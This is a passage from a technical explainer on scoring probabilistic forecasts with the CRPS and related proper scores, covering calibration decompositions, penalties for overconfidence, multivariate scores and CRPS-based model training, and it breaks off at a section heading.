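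The forecaster with the wrong sign is a more extreme case. Its high forecasts go with low outcomes, so the best order-preserving correction is to issue the unconditional distribution every time. The isotonic version gives a miscalibration of 0.592 and a discrimination of zero, while the full recipe gives 0.826 and 0.234. The isotonic result is reasonable because few users would think to treat a high forecast as a sign of a low outcome.

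In practice, many pairs of forecasts have no order. The distribution functions of two normal forecasts with different standard deviations always cross, often far out in a tail. If hardly any pairs are comparable, the method can fit each outcome almost perfectly, and the split degenerates as the Candille–Talagrand version does. Arnold and colleagues therefore cut off the tails beyond the range of the observed outcomes, widening the range if necessary until the cut changes the average CRPS by less than 0.1%. For one set of normal forecasts with varying means and variances, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more, depending on the dataset.

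The method also scores the recalibrated forecasts on the same outcomes used to fit them. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which uses the Brier score version, warns that such a fit can be optimistic in small samples and that it describes the evaluation data rather than providing a deployable correction. Even an ideal forecaster will usually show some miscalibration in a finite sample.

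### Hersbach's version for ensembles

Hersbach published the oldest of these splits for the CRPS in 2000, and it remains popular for ensembles. The evaluator sorts the m members on each occasion and examines the gaps between neighbours. With ten members, the outcome should fall below the gap between the third and fourth about 30% of the time. For each gap, the evaluator squares the difference between the expected frequency and an estimate of the observed one, then multiplies it by the gap's average width. The sum over all gaps is the miscalibration. It resembles a check of the rank histogram that gives wide gaps more weight. Discrimination is then set to the value that makes the components combine to give the average CRPS.

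Hersbach's original formula includes the regions below the lowest member and above the highest. Arnold and colleagues suggest a modified formula that leaves out these regions and estimates the frequencies slightly differently, which makes it easier to extend beyond ensembles.

Both formulas can give wrong results when forecasts are badly wrong. In the earlier example, the forecaster issues 0 °C and 40 °C as a two-member ensemble every day, while temperatures have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The CRPS is 10 °C and the uncertainty is 1.13 °C. Since the forecast never changes, its discrimination should be zero and its miscalibration 8.87 °C. The original formula gives a miscalibration of zero and a discrimination of −8.87 °C. The modified formula gives a miscalibration of 10 °C and a discrimination of 1.13 °C, which equals the uncertainty and so would mean perfect discrimination.

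The modified formula fails in a different way when the ensemble has collapsed. All gaps between the members have zero width, so the modified miscalibration is zero. In the simulation, the formula gives the collapsed forecaster parts of 0, 0 and 0.798, the same as the climatological forecaster. An evaluator who relied on it would conclude that a forecast with no spread was perfectly calibrated. The original formula does count the outcomes outside the ensemble, but its values for miscalibration and discrimination, both 0.399, are too high.

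### Rain at Frankfurt

Arnold and colleagues compared the versions on ECMWF's 52-member ensemble forecasts of daily rainfall. For one-day-ahead forecasts at Frankfurt Airport in 2015 and 2016, the average CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. The table shows their results beside the long-run values for the simulation's collapsed forecaster, whose miscalibration and discrimination are equal in every version.

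| Version | Calibration it targets | Collapsed: miscalibration | Frankfurt: miscalibration | Frankfurt: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candille–Talagrand, no repeated forecasts | Auto-calibration | 0.798 | 0.75 mm | 1.21 mm |
| Isotonicity-based | Isotonic | 0.234 | 0.34 mm | 0.80 mm |
| Quantile-based | Quantile | 0.234 | 0.18 mm | 0.64 mm |
| Brier-based | Threshold | 0.151 | 0.16 mm | 0.62 mm |
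| Modified Hersbach | Close to a flat rank histogram | 0 | 0.08 mm | 0.54 mm |

The Brier-based version understates both parts for the collapsed forecaster because a point forecast gives only a probability of 0 or 1 at each threshold. These probabilities omit the forecast's distance from the threshold, which recalibration could have used.

At Frankfurt, miscalibration accounts for 45% of the score under the isotonic split but only 11% under the modified Hersbach split. Part of the isotonic figure may come from overfitting, but the Hersbach figure is hard to trust for an ensemble that may be too narrow. A miscalibration value means little unless the evaluator names the split used, and comparisons between forecasts should use the same split and the same outcomes.

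The isotonic split also showed that scores at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich worsened as the lead time grew from one to five days because discrimination fell. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the CRPS considerably. Methods that assume a distribution of fixed shape kept more discrimination, while more flexible methods were better calibrated.

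Arnold and colleagues found a similar contrast among methods for adding uncertainty to neural network predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which produces varied predictions by switching off random parts of the network, had high discrimination and poor calibration, as expected of a forecast that is informative but represents its uncertainty poorly.

The isotonic version is the best choice for most evaluations. Its computing time grows with the square of the number of cases, and Arnold and colleagues suggest it for fewer than about 100,000. Hersbach's version is much faster on large archives, but an evaluator who uses it should also check the spread-error ratio. For interval forecasts, *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) applies the same three-part split to the interval score, which depends on an interval's width and on how far outcomes fall outside it. The miscalibration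 part can reveal intervals that have the right coverage overall but not when the forecaster issues a particular interval.

### Tracing a change in the score

Miscalibration covers bias as well as wrong spread. In the simulation, a shift of one unit worsens the score slightly more than complete collapse of the spread, and a developer could not tell from the size of the miscalibration alone which had occurred. A developer comparing two versions of a model can use the Gaussian formula to separate the two.

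Leutbecher and Haiden attributed the change in the formula's score for ECMWF's Cycle 47r1 step by step. They changed the error ε first, then the spread-error ratio, then the bias relative to ε. The three contributions add up exactly to the total change.

Suppose an upgrade reduces ε from 2 °C to 1.8 °C but also lowers the spread-error ratio from 1 to 0.5. The expected CRPS improves from 1.128 °C to 1.098 °C, so a developer who saw only the CRPS would approve the upgrade. The smaller error improved the score by 0.113 °C, and the missing spread worsened it by 0.082 °C. Restoring the ratio to 1 would lower the score to 1.016 °C.

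The attribution depends on the order of the steps, so the upgrade alone does not determine the percentages. If the developer changed the spread first, the contributions would be 0.122 °C and 0.092 °C, which is a small difference in this case.

Leutbecher and Haiden attributed 86% of the deterioration in Cycle 47r1's CRPS for tropical temperature to bias and almost none to spread. The comparison covered five-day forecasts from mid-July to the end of October 2019. The formula reproduced both the total change over the tropics and its geographical pattern, which makes the attribution more credible. Adjusting the ensemble's spread would therefore not have addressed the main cause of the worse CRPS.

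### What a point forecast is worth with a proper spread

An evaluator can also ignore a forecast's stated uncertainty and estimate how well the forecast would score with a suitable spread. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) do this for weather models that issue a single value. They apply isotonic distributional regression to each model's point forecasts and the outcomes, then compute the average CRPS of the resulting distributions, which they call the potential CRPS.

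For a point forecast, the ordinary CRPS is the mean absolute error, so the isotonic miscalibration is the mean absolute error minus the potential CRPS. The potential CRPS is uncertainty minus discrimination. In the simulation with signal and noise, the collapsed forecaster has an ordinary CRPS of 0.798 and a long-run potential CRPS of 0.564. The ideal forecaster has the same long-run potential CRPS.

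Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the measure with 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome depends on a known weather state. They compute four point forecasts from that state, and the four always rise and fall together.

| Point forecast | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 5.00 | 3.52 |
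| 90% quantile of the outcome | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The unconditional distribution of outcomes scores about 5.21. The median's absolute error is barely lower than this, and the 90% quantile's is far higher. With a proper spread, all four forecasts score a third lower than the unconditional distribution, because they contain the same information. The measure depends only on how a forecast ranks the cases, so applying an increasing transformation to the forecast doesn't change it.

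The weather comparison evaluated two machine-learned models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, against ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution model, using 2020 forecasts of surface pressure, temperature and wind speed from one to ten days ahead. When all three models started from the same ECMWF estimate of the atmosphere, and the evaluators used that estimate as the truth, GraphCast had the best potential CRPS for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat the physics-based model for pressure and wind, but not for temperature. For temperature, the potential CRPS ranged from about 0.20 °C one day ahead to less than 1 °C ten days ahead.

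The potential CRPS of the single high-resolution forecast was also close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's full operational ensemble, somewhat better one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days. Gneiting and colleagues expected two errors to roughly offset: fitting the spread to the evaluation data makes the point forecast look better than it is, while a single value lacks the ensemble's information about the day's uncertainty.

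That missing information limits what recalibration can restore. Two days with the same point forecast get the same distribution, even if one is settled and the other unsettled. In the earlier example, the true standard deviation is 1 °C on some days and 3 °C on others. If the point forecast does not indicate which kind of day it is, the best recalibrated forecast has an average CRPS of 1.19 °C, compared with 1.13 °C for a forecaster who knows the kind of day.

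The method needs several hundred to a few thousand cases. An evaluator who suspects that an ensemble has collapsed can apply it to the ensemble mean and compare the resulting potential CRPS with the ensemble's actual CRPS. A large gap means that the model's forecasts contain much more information about the outcome than its stated probabilities convey. A good potential CRPS is not evidence that the uncertainty users received was good, because the calculation discards that uncertainty.

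### Shift and dispersion

*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits the CRPS of a single forecast and outcome into a dispersion part and a shift part. The dispersion part is the CRPS the forecast would have received if the outcome had equalled its median. The shift part is the rest, labelled by whether the forecast was too high or too low. For the bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, an outcome of 22.5 °C gives a CRPS of 1.57 °C, of which 0.47 °C is dispersion and 1.10 °C is shift.

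The dispersion part does not measure miscalibration. For a normal forecast it is 0.234 times the stated standard deviation, so it averages 0.234 for the ideal forecaster, 0.330 for the climatological forecaster and zero for the collapsed one. Minimising it would therefore favour collapse. With one outcome per forecast, the split cannot show whether the stated spread was right.

It is more revealing when the evaluator can compare the forecast with a whole distribution of outcomes. The CRPS is then replaced by the Cramér distance, ∫ (F − G)² dz, which is the same integral that measures miscalibration. Resin and colleagues used it on 29 climate models' distributions of monthly maximum summer temperatures at 136 European grid cells. Most models were shifted consistently in one direction, and the models' distributions were generally too wide. Yet the dispersion parts were largely negligible under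 the Cramér distance, and they were more visible under the area between the curves, ∫ |F − G| dz.

In the simulation, the squaring makes missing spread count for less relative to a shift. Halving the correct spread gives a Cramér distance of 0.046, and shifting the forecast by one standard deviation gives 0.271, so the missing spread counts for 17% as much as the shift. Without the squaring, the areas are 0.40 and 1.00, so it counts for 40% as much.

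## Choosing a score that penalises overconfidence

Squaring the gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions makes the CRPS proper, but it also means that the score penalises too little spread only lightly. Other proper scores penalise overconfidence far more heavily while still giving the true distribution the best expected score. However, most of them need a more detailed forecast or react more strongly to single outcomes.

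### The same faults under five scores

Four alternatives are common for a single quantity. If f is the forecast's density, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation, they are as follows, with lower values better:

- logarithmic: −ln f(y)
- quadratic: ∫ f(z)² dz − 2f(y)
- spherical: −f(y)/√(∫ f(z)² dz)
- Dawid–Sebastiani: ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

The logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores are strictly proper. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two forecasts with the same mean and variance. For normal forecasts, it equals twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant.

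The next table uses the earlier simulation, in which the signal and the noise each have variance 1. It shows how much worse, on average, each of the other forecasters scores than the ideal forecaster. The first three see the signal but state the wrong spread.

| Score | Half the spread | Double the spread | No spread | Climatological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
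| Spherical | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.531 | 0.085 |
| Quadratic | 0.133 | 0.066 | no limit | 0.083 |
| Logarithmic | 0.807 | 0.318 | no limit | 0.347 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani | 1.614 | 0.636 | no limit | 0.693 |

The rows have different units, so scores can only be compared within a row. The CRPS ranks the forecaster who states half the right spread far better than the climatological one, while the quadratic, logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores reverse that order. Those three scores also penalise halving the spread more than doubling it, whereas the CRPS penalises doubling twice as much as halving.

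### Why the CRPS prefers the narrower forecast

The theorem by Buchweitz and colleagues extends this pattern to every family of distributions that differ only in scale. For any factor k above 1, the CRPS favours a forecast with 1/k of the true spread over one with k times the true spread. The quadratic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores favour the wider forecast, and the spherical score rates the two equally.

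The proof for the CRPS takes two steps. Let d(F, G) be the expected loss from stating F when the truth is G, over and above the loss from stating G. For the CRPS it is ∫ (F − G)² dz, which has two useful properties:

- It is symmetric, so d(F, G) = d(G, F).
- Stretching both distributions by k multiplies it by k, because the curves keep their heights while the horizontal axis becomes k times as long.

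Write Gₖ for the true distribution G stretched by k. By symmetry, d(Gₖ, G) equals d(G, Gₖ). The pair G and Gₖ is the pair G₁/ₖ and G stretched by k, so

d(Gₖ, G) = k × d(G₁/ₖ, G).

Overstating the spread by a factor k therefore raises the expected CRPS by exactly k times as much as understating it by the same factor. This is why, with normal forecasts, doubling the spread raises the expected CRPS by 16.2%, while halving it raises the expected CRPS by 8.1%.

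The quadratic score's excess loss is ∫ (f − g)² dz, which is also symmetric. But stretching a density by k divides its height by k, so this integral shrinks by a factor of k, and halving the spread costs twice as much as doubling it. The spherical and Dawid–Sebastiani scores lack the symmetry and need separate calculations. For the latter, narrowness costs more by k² − 1/k² − 4 ln k, which is always positive. (The paper prints 2 ln k, a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

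The logarithmic score has no such general rule. For a normal forecast with k times the true spread, the excess loss is ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½, which is 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when k is ½ and 0.32 when k is 2. The score divides the squared error by the forecast variance, so the loss grows quickly as the spread shrinks but only logarithmically as it widens. Exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull forecasts also lose more when the spread is too small. The two penalties are equal for the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, and the pattern reverses for the inverse gamma. For Poisson counts, whose spread grows with their average rate, halving the rate adds less loss than doubling it.

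Two errors can also be matched by their size in degrees instead of by the same factor. If the true standard deviation is 2 °C, stating 1 °C raises the expected CRPS by 8.1% and stating 3 °C raises it by 5.0%, so for equal errors in degrees the CRPS penalises the narrow forecast more. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found the same for the multivariate version of the CRPS when they measured errors as amounts of variance. The theorem therefore does not imply that a forecaster whose error is symmetric in degrees should favour a narrower forecast.

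### Rankings of real forecasters

Buchweitz and colleagues looked for the asymmetry in three sets of real forecasts. The first was from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions that US health authorities used. The researchers ranked ten leading forecasters by the logarithmic score and by the CRPS, using weekly forecasts of deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. The four whose forecasts had the highest variance ranked on average 2 places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS, while the four with the lowest variance ranked on average 1.75 places lower. One team fell from fourth by the logarithmic score to eighth by the CRPS, and another rose from sixth to second. The Hub's own combined forecast came first under both.

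The second set came from the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales. Among the public forecasts of the 50 best teams, the logarithmic score again favoured those with high variance, while the CRPS favoured those with low variance.

These rankings show that the choice of score matters, but they don't show which forecasters had the right spread. Both sets also consisted of quantiles, which Buchweitz and colleagues had to convert into densities to compute a logarithmic score, so the conversion may explain part of the difference.

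In the third test, Buchweitz and colleagues changed the spread directly. They took 30 climate models' distributions of monthly maximum summer temperature for 1950–2014, at 3,055 grid points, and shifted each model's mean to match the observations. Where a model's distribution was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average excess loss under the CRPS fell for all 30 models. The average excess loss under the logarithmic score also fell for all 30 when they made distributions that were too narrow too wide by the same factor. The simulated and observed distributions differed in shape, so the asymmetry does not depend on the exact conditions of the theorem.

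The Covid and M5 comparisons averaged ranks instead of scores, which can favour narrow forecasts whichever score is used. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, simulated 100,000 short test sets from a standard normal distribution. They compared the 99% quantile of the true forecast with that of a forecast with 85% of the right spread. With four outcomes per test set, the narrow forecast had the better average score on most sets, and its mean rank was 1.09 against 1.91. Yet its score over all the sets was worse. Most short test sets contain no outcome in the tail, so the narrow forecast usually scores slightly better and occasionally much worse, and ranks ignore the size of these differences.

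The same applies to the logarithmic score. The forecast with 85% of the right spread beats the true one on 64% of occasions, so averaging ranks may have hidden some of the logarithmic score's preference for wider forecasts in the Covid data. In the simulation by Corani and colleagues, ranks based on the CRPS favoured the true forecast, though only narrowly for the shortest test sets. Evaluators should average the scores themselves and treat win rates with caution.

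### When the spread may change

Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who suspects that the right spread has changed since it was learned. They assume that the change is as likely to multiply the spread by any factor as to divide it by that factor, and that the forecaster must stay within the same family of distributions. The old spread is then generally no longer the best one to state, and whether a wider or narrower spread is better depends on the score.

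In the earlier example, where the standard deviation has either doubled or halved, the best normal forecast under the CRPS is about 15% wider than the old one. Under the logarithmic score, the best forecast's variance is the average of the two possible variances, which makes the forecast 46% wider than the old one. Under the quadratic score, the best forecast is about 14% narrower.

When the truth is fixed, the quadratic score penalises a forecast more for being too narrow than for being too wide. In the quadratic result, however, the forecast is fixed and the truth varies. The score penalises an error more when the true distribution is narrow, so a forecaster unsure of the truth guards against that case by forecasting more narrowly. A score that penalises narrow forecasts therefore does not necessarily encourage a doubtful forecaster to widen them.

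The theorem gives a test for scores with a symmetric excess loss. Let h(k) be the factor by which the excess loss is multiplied when both distributions are stretched by k. This factor is k for the CRPS and 1/k for the quadratic score. If the ratio (h(k) − 1)/d(Gₖ, G) falls as k rises above 1, some wider forecast beats the old one. If the ratio rises, some narrower forecast beats it. Buchweitz and colleagues work this out for exponential distributions, where the CRPS again favours widening the forecast and the quadratic score favours narrowing it.

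The theorem gives the direction of the best adjustment but not its size. If the spread could have changed by only 10% either way, the best widening under the logarithmic score would be 0.9%, and a forecaster who widened by 46% would do worse than one who changed nothing.

### The logarithmic score or the CRPS

The main argument for the logarithmic score is that its penalty for too little spread has no upper limit. A normal forecast with a tenth of the right spread scores 47 nats worse per case, on average, than one with the right spread, but its expected CRPS is only 32% higher. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast gave zero density to the outcome that occurs. Supporters argue that this forces forecasters to consider every possibility, even unlikely ones. Critics reply that forecasters then have to assign tiny, arbitrary probabilities to outcomes just to avoid an infinite loss.

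A single outcome can also decide a comparison. Suppose the honest forecast is a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a rival gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 4 °C, and a faulty thermometer records 30 °C. By the logarithmic score, the rival gains 8.7 nats, which cancels the honest forecaster's average lead over 27 days. By the CRPS, the rival gains 1.1 °C, which cancels about six days of that lead. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that when the outcome is far from the centre of a normal forecast, the logarithmic score grows with the square of the distance and the CRPS only in proportion to it. Both scores can grow without limit, but Bolin and Wallin also propose a version of the CRPS that counts distances only up to a chosen cap and is still proper.

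Ensembles create a practical difficulty for the logarithmic score, which needs a density that ten members don't provide. An evaluator has to estimate one by smoothing the members, and the smoothing affects the result. Roordink and Hess left the logarithmic score out of their comparison of regression methods in *Scoring rule nets*, partly because it depended so much on how they estimated the density. The CRPS avoids this problem because it can be computed directly from the members.

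The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only an ensemble's mean and variance, which are easy to compute, and its penalty grows without limit as the ensemble's spread shrinks to zero. With few members, however, it rewards too much spread, because the sample variance is sometimes far too small by chance and dividing by it gives a very large penalty. For M independent normal members, the expected score is best when their standard deviation is √((M − 1)/(M − 3)) times the true one, which is 13% too large with ten members and 2% too large with fifty. With two or three members, the expected score is infinite whatever the spread.

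### Prediction intervals and human experts

People rarely state whole distributions, but they can give an interval. If an interval from l to u should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside).

The interval score is proper for the two quantiles at the ends of the interval. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) points out in its account of scores for financial losses that the CRPS combines errors at all quantile levels, while the interval score uses only two. An evaluator can therefore set how heavily the score penalises overly narrow forecasts by choosing the interval. The table shows how much a wrong spread raises the expected score of a normal forecast.

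| Score | Half the spread | Double the spread | No spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% interval | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| CRPS | 8% | 16% | 41% |
| 90% interval | 52% | 60% | 287% |
| 98% interval | 171% | 75% | 1,397% |

In the simulation, a forecaster who sees the signal but gives half the right spread beats the climatological forecaster on the CRPS and loses on the 90% interval score. However, the interval score needs a longer record, because a wide interval's score depends on rare misses. It also gives no information about the centre of the distribution.

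Roger Cooke, who developed a widely used method for combining expert judgements, objects to this whole family of scores. In *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (2022), he considers outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The central 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected interval score of 0.95. An expert who claims that the single point 0.5 has a 40% chance of being right scores 0.83, which is better. But the two statements answer different questions. Cooke notes that the single point loses this advantage if everyone must give a 90% interval, because it then scores 5.

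Cooke's example for the CRPS is harder to dismiss. One expert spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 0.7 and so rules out 30% of the outcomes. Another spreads it evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and rules out 60%. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197. The honest expert, who spreads it evenly from 0 to 1, has a better (lower) score of 0.167, as a proper score requires. But the CRPS does not separate the two dishonest experts, even though one is much more overconfident than the other.

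*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) extends the criticism to the logarithmic score. In its example, two experts each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, with stated chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, each on 100 days. For the first expert, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it rains on 1% of days when the stated chance is below 50% and on 99% when it is above. The second expert is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34 on Brier's original scale) and the better logarithmic score. The example is a limited criticism of these scores, because the second expert separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and is only too cautious, which a user who noticed could correct. Still, it shows that no single proper score, even one that penalises overconfidence severely, can replace a calibration check.

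### Units and scale

The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, so changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100. (Nane and Cooke give a factor of 10,000, but they derive it from one part of an integral instead of the whole score.) An average CRPS over forecasts of river levels in metres and rainfall in millimetres is therefore meaningless.

Scale matters even when every outcome has the same unit. If the true standard deviation is 1 °C on settled days and 3 °C on unsettled days, halving the stated spread worsens the expected CRPS three times as much on the unsettled days. If one forecaster is better on settled days and another is better by the same relative amount on unsettled days, the CRPS favours the second, the quadratic score favours the first, and the logarithmic score rates them equal.

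Missing forecasts cause a related problem, because skipping difficult days improves a forecaster's average CRPS. An honest forecaster averages 1.13 °C over all days but only 0.56 °C over the settled ones. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since an honest forecast scores ln 3 higher on unsettled days. Buchweitz and colleagues write that this score is immune, but that is true only of the excess over an honest forecast. Whatever the score, forecasters should be compared on the same cases.

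Skill scores, which divide a forecast's score by that of a reference forecast, are a common remedy but are generally not proper. Dividing the scores for each series by a constant fixed in advance keeps them proper. Corani and colleagues tried three such constants, all calculated from past data, on 30,490 series of retail sales, and the choice did not change which of two models scored better.

Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which removes the dependence on scale and stays strictly proper. Written as a penalty, it is

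E|X − y| / E|X − X'| + ½ ln E|X − X'|.

The scaled CRPS uses the same two averages as the CRPS, so it works on raw ensembles, but it divides the error by the spread instead of subtracting the spread. As the spread shrinks, this ratio grows without limit. In the simulation with signal and noise, the excess loss is 0.235 for a forecaster with half the right spread, 0.137 for one with double the right spread, and 0.173 for the climatological forecaster. The scaled CRPS therefore penalises overconfidence as the logarithmic score does, though more mildly, and its penalty for a distant outcome grows only in proportion to the distance.

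Bolin and Wallin tested the scaled CRPS on a model whose outcomes vary strongly in scale over time. In 500 simulated series of 600 outcomes each, they counted how often each score ranked the model with the right overall spread above models with slightly wrong values. The scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score did almost equally well, and the CRPS did considerably worse.

The scaled version is undefined or infinite when the ensemble spread is zero, which happens often with rainfall because every member is dry. Small ensembles also make the denominator noisy. Sometimes scale should also affect the score. Bolin and Wallin point out that for forecasts of disease cases by county, treating all relative errors alike would give people in small counties more weight than people in large ones.

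Nane and Cooke offer a different scale-invariant version. They replace the outcome with its PIT value v, the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, and score that against a uniform distribution, which gives v² − v + ⅓. They acknowledge that this score is not proper. It is lowest when v is ½, so an expert could get close to the minimum every time by stating an enormously wide distribution around a sensible centre. It also does not reveal a consistent bias, since PIT values of 0.4 and 0.6 receive the same score.

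Nane and Cooke use it to test for overconfidence, the usual fault of experts. Their data contain 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 studies, and the outcomes fell in the extreme tails of the stated distributions far too often. They turned each expert's scores into a p-value for the hypothesis of good calibration and weighted the experts by these p-values. On the standard test in Cooke's method, the combined forecasts had a median p-value of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for equal weights. The best version of Cooke's method reached 0.64, but they had tuned it on the same data.

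### Rare extremes

An evaluator who cares about floods can give high thresholds more weight in the CRPS integral:

∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

This threshold-weighted CRPS stays proper for any non-negative weights w, and it makes errors about high values count for more relative to errors about ordinary ones. But it is still lenient towards forecasts that rule out a rare event. In the example of the street with a 1% chance of a flood one metre deep, the forecast that rules out a flood scores 1% worse than the true forecast at every threshold up to a metre, so it scores 1% worse under any weights.

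The logarithmic score of the event itself is much stricter than the CRPS. Ruling out the flood gives an infinite expected penalty. Stating a probability of 0.1% instead of 1% raises the expected logarithmic score by 25% and the expected CRPS by 0.8%. The logarithmic score also penalises exaggeration, and its expected value more than doubles if the stated probability is 10%.

When an evaluator averages scores over many sites, those with the heaviest tails can dominate the average. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) adapts Bolin and Wallin's idea to the tail, so that sites with different tail scales get comparable weight.

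### Several variables at once

A forecast can have the right spread at every location and still be wrong about how the locations vary together. If a forecaster treats the water levels at two neighbouring ports as independent, the forecast will understate the chance that both flood on the same night, and calculating the CRPS separately at each port cannot detect this error.

The energy score extends the CRPS to several variables by replacing the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two points:

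E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X'‖.

The energy score is strictly proper and works on raw ensembles. It also has the asymmetry described in the theorem, so doubling all the spreads raises the expected score twice as much as halving them. Its main weakness is that it responds only weakly to wrong correlations. Pinson and Tastu calculated the effect for two normal variables with the right means and variances. If the variables are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent, the expected score rises by only about 7%. Forecasting a correlation of 0.4 when the true value is 0.8 raises it by less than 2%.

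The variogram score is based on the differences between variables. For each pair, it squares the gap between |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ and the forecast's average of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ, then adds up the results. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment and found the same weak response for the energy score but a change of about 25% for the variogram score. In tests on financial data, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) found that the variogram score with p = 0.5 identified the true model most often.

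The variogram score is not enough on its own. It is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* notes, and it misses a bias shared by all variables because adding the same amount to each leaves the score unchanged. The multivariate Dawid–Sebastiani score also responds to correlations, but computing it requires inverting the ensemble's covariance matrix, which *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) names as a major limitation for small samples. Roordink and Hess propose adding the CRPS of one variable to the CRPS of the next given the observed value of the first. Their conditional CRPS responded more strongly to wrong correlations than the energy and logarithmic scores did, but it can be used only if these conditional distributions can be computed from the forecast.

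Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, give an example of what the CRPS and the energy score can miss. They trained a diffusion model to forecast weekly sea level at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast and drew 500 ensemble members for each of 184 start dates. At every lead time from 2 to 12 weeks, the model had a better CRPS, averaged over the gauges, than random historical draws, but a worse variogram score. The largest shortfall was between Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, whose levels have a correlation of 0.98.

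Howard and Barnes shuffled the members separately at each gauge to see how much each score depends on the joint structure. Shuffling keeps each gauge's distribution but destroys the correlations between gauges. The energy score barely changed, while the variogram score changed substantially. Evaluators can run the same check on any ensemble with very little computation.

A proper score can fail to detect a fault when the number of cases is limited. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends finding out the practical conditions under which a score can identify an error. An evaluator can do this by simulating forecasts that have the suspected fault, with the same number of variables and cases as the real data.

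### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Score to use | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ensembles of one quantity | CRPS | Spread-error ratio and rank histogram |
| Ranking ensembles when overconfidence is costly or scale varies | Scaled CRPS | A rule for ensembles with zero spread |
| Ranking forecasts that have densities | Logarithmic score, with the CRPS beside it | A look at the few outcomes that contribute most |
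| Incentives for human forecasters | Interval score at levels fixed in advance, such as 90% | Coverage over many questions |
| Rare extremes | Logarithmic score of the event, or threshold-weighted CRPS for the whole upper range | Observed frequency of the event at each stated probability |
| Several variables | Energy score together with the variogram score | CRPS for each variable, and the shuffling check |

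## Training and tuning forecasts with the CRPS

Developers use the CRPS to build forecasts as well as to rank them. They compute its average over past cases, called the training loss, and adjust a model's settings step by step to lower it. Developers now train several global weather models this way. The spread of these models' forecasts has not collapsed, but training on the CRPS controls it only loosely, so developers need to check it separately and sometimes correct it.

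### Why training can leave the spread wrong

For an unbiased normal forecast with 80% of the spread it needs, reducing the error of its mean by 1% lowers the expected CRPS by 1.1%, while increasing its spread by 1% lowers it by only 0.09%. Training can therefore favour a version like the upgrade in the earlier example, which reduced the error of the mean but left the forecast with half the spread it needed.

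A forecast with the smaller error and the right spread would score even better. Training should find it given enough data and a flexible enough model, but in practice the model or the data may make that impossible. Daniel Wilks, an atmospheric scientist, warned in 2018 that minimising a proper score does not guarantee calibration, because the minimum may be "a compromise between calibration and resolution". Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues quote this remark in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) and apply it to forecasts of extremes.

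One cause of forecasts with too little uncertainty is a model family that excludes the true distribution. According to Wessel and colleagues, it is well known that fitting a model with the CRPS tends to give narrower forecasts than fitting it by maximum likelihood, which minimises the logarithmic score. In the earlier example of settled and unsettled days, a model that must use the same standard deviation for all days gets 1.88 °C when fitted with the CRPS and 2.24 °C when fitted by maximum likelihood.

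Overfitting can have the same effect. Baran and Mihalina (2026) trained networks on 2017 data to correct ECMWF's temperature forecasts, then tested them on 2018, in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*. One network had a root-mean-square error of 1.59 °C on the training year and 1.76 °C on the test year. The uncorrected ensemble's error rose by only 1%, so the second year was only slightly harder to forecast. A spread that matched the training errors would be 91% as wide as it should be for the test year. By the formula for normal forecasts, that shortfall would raise the CRPS by 0.2%, so a developer who watched only the score would probably miss it.

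### Weather models trained on the CRPS
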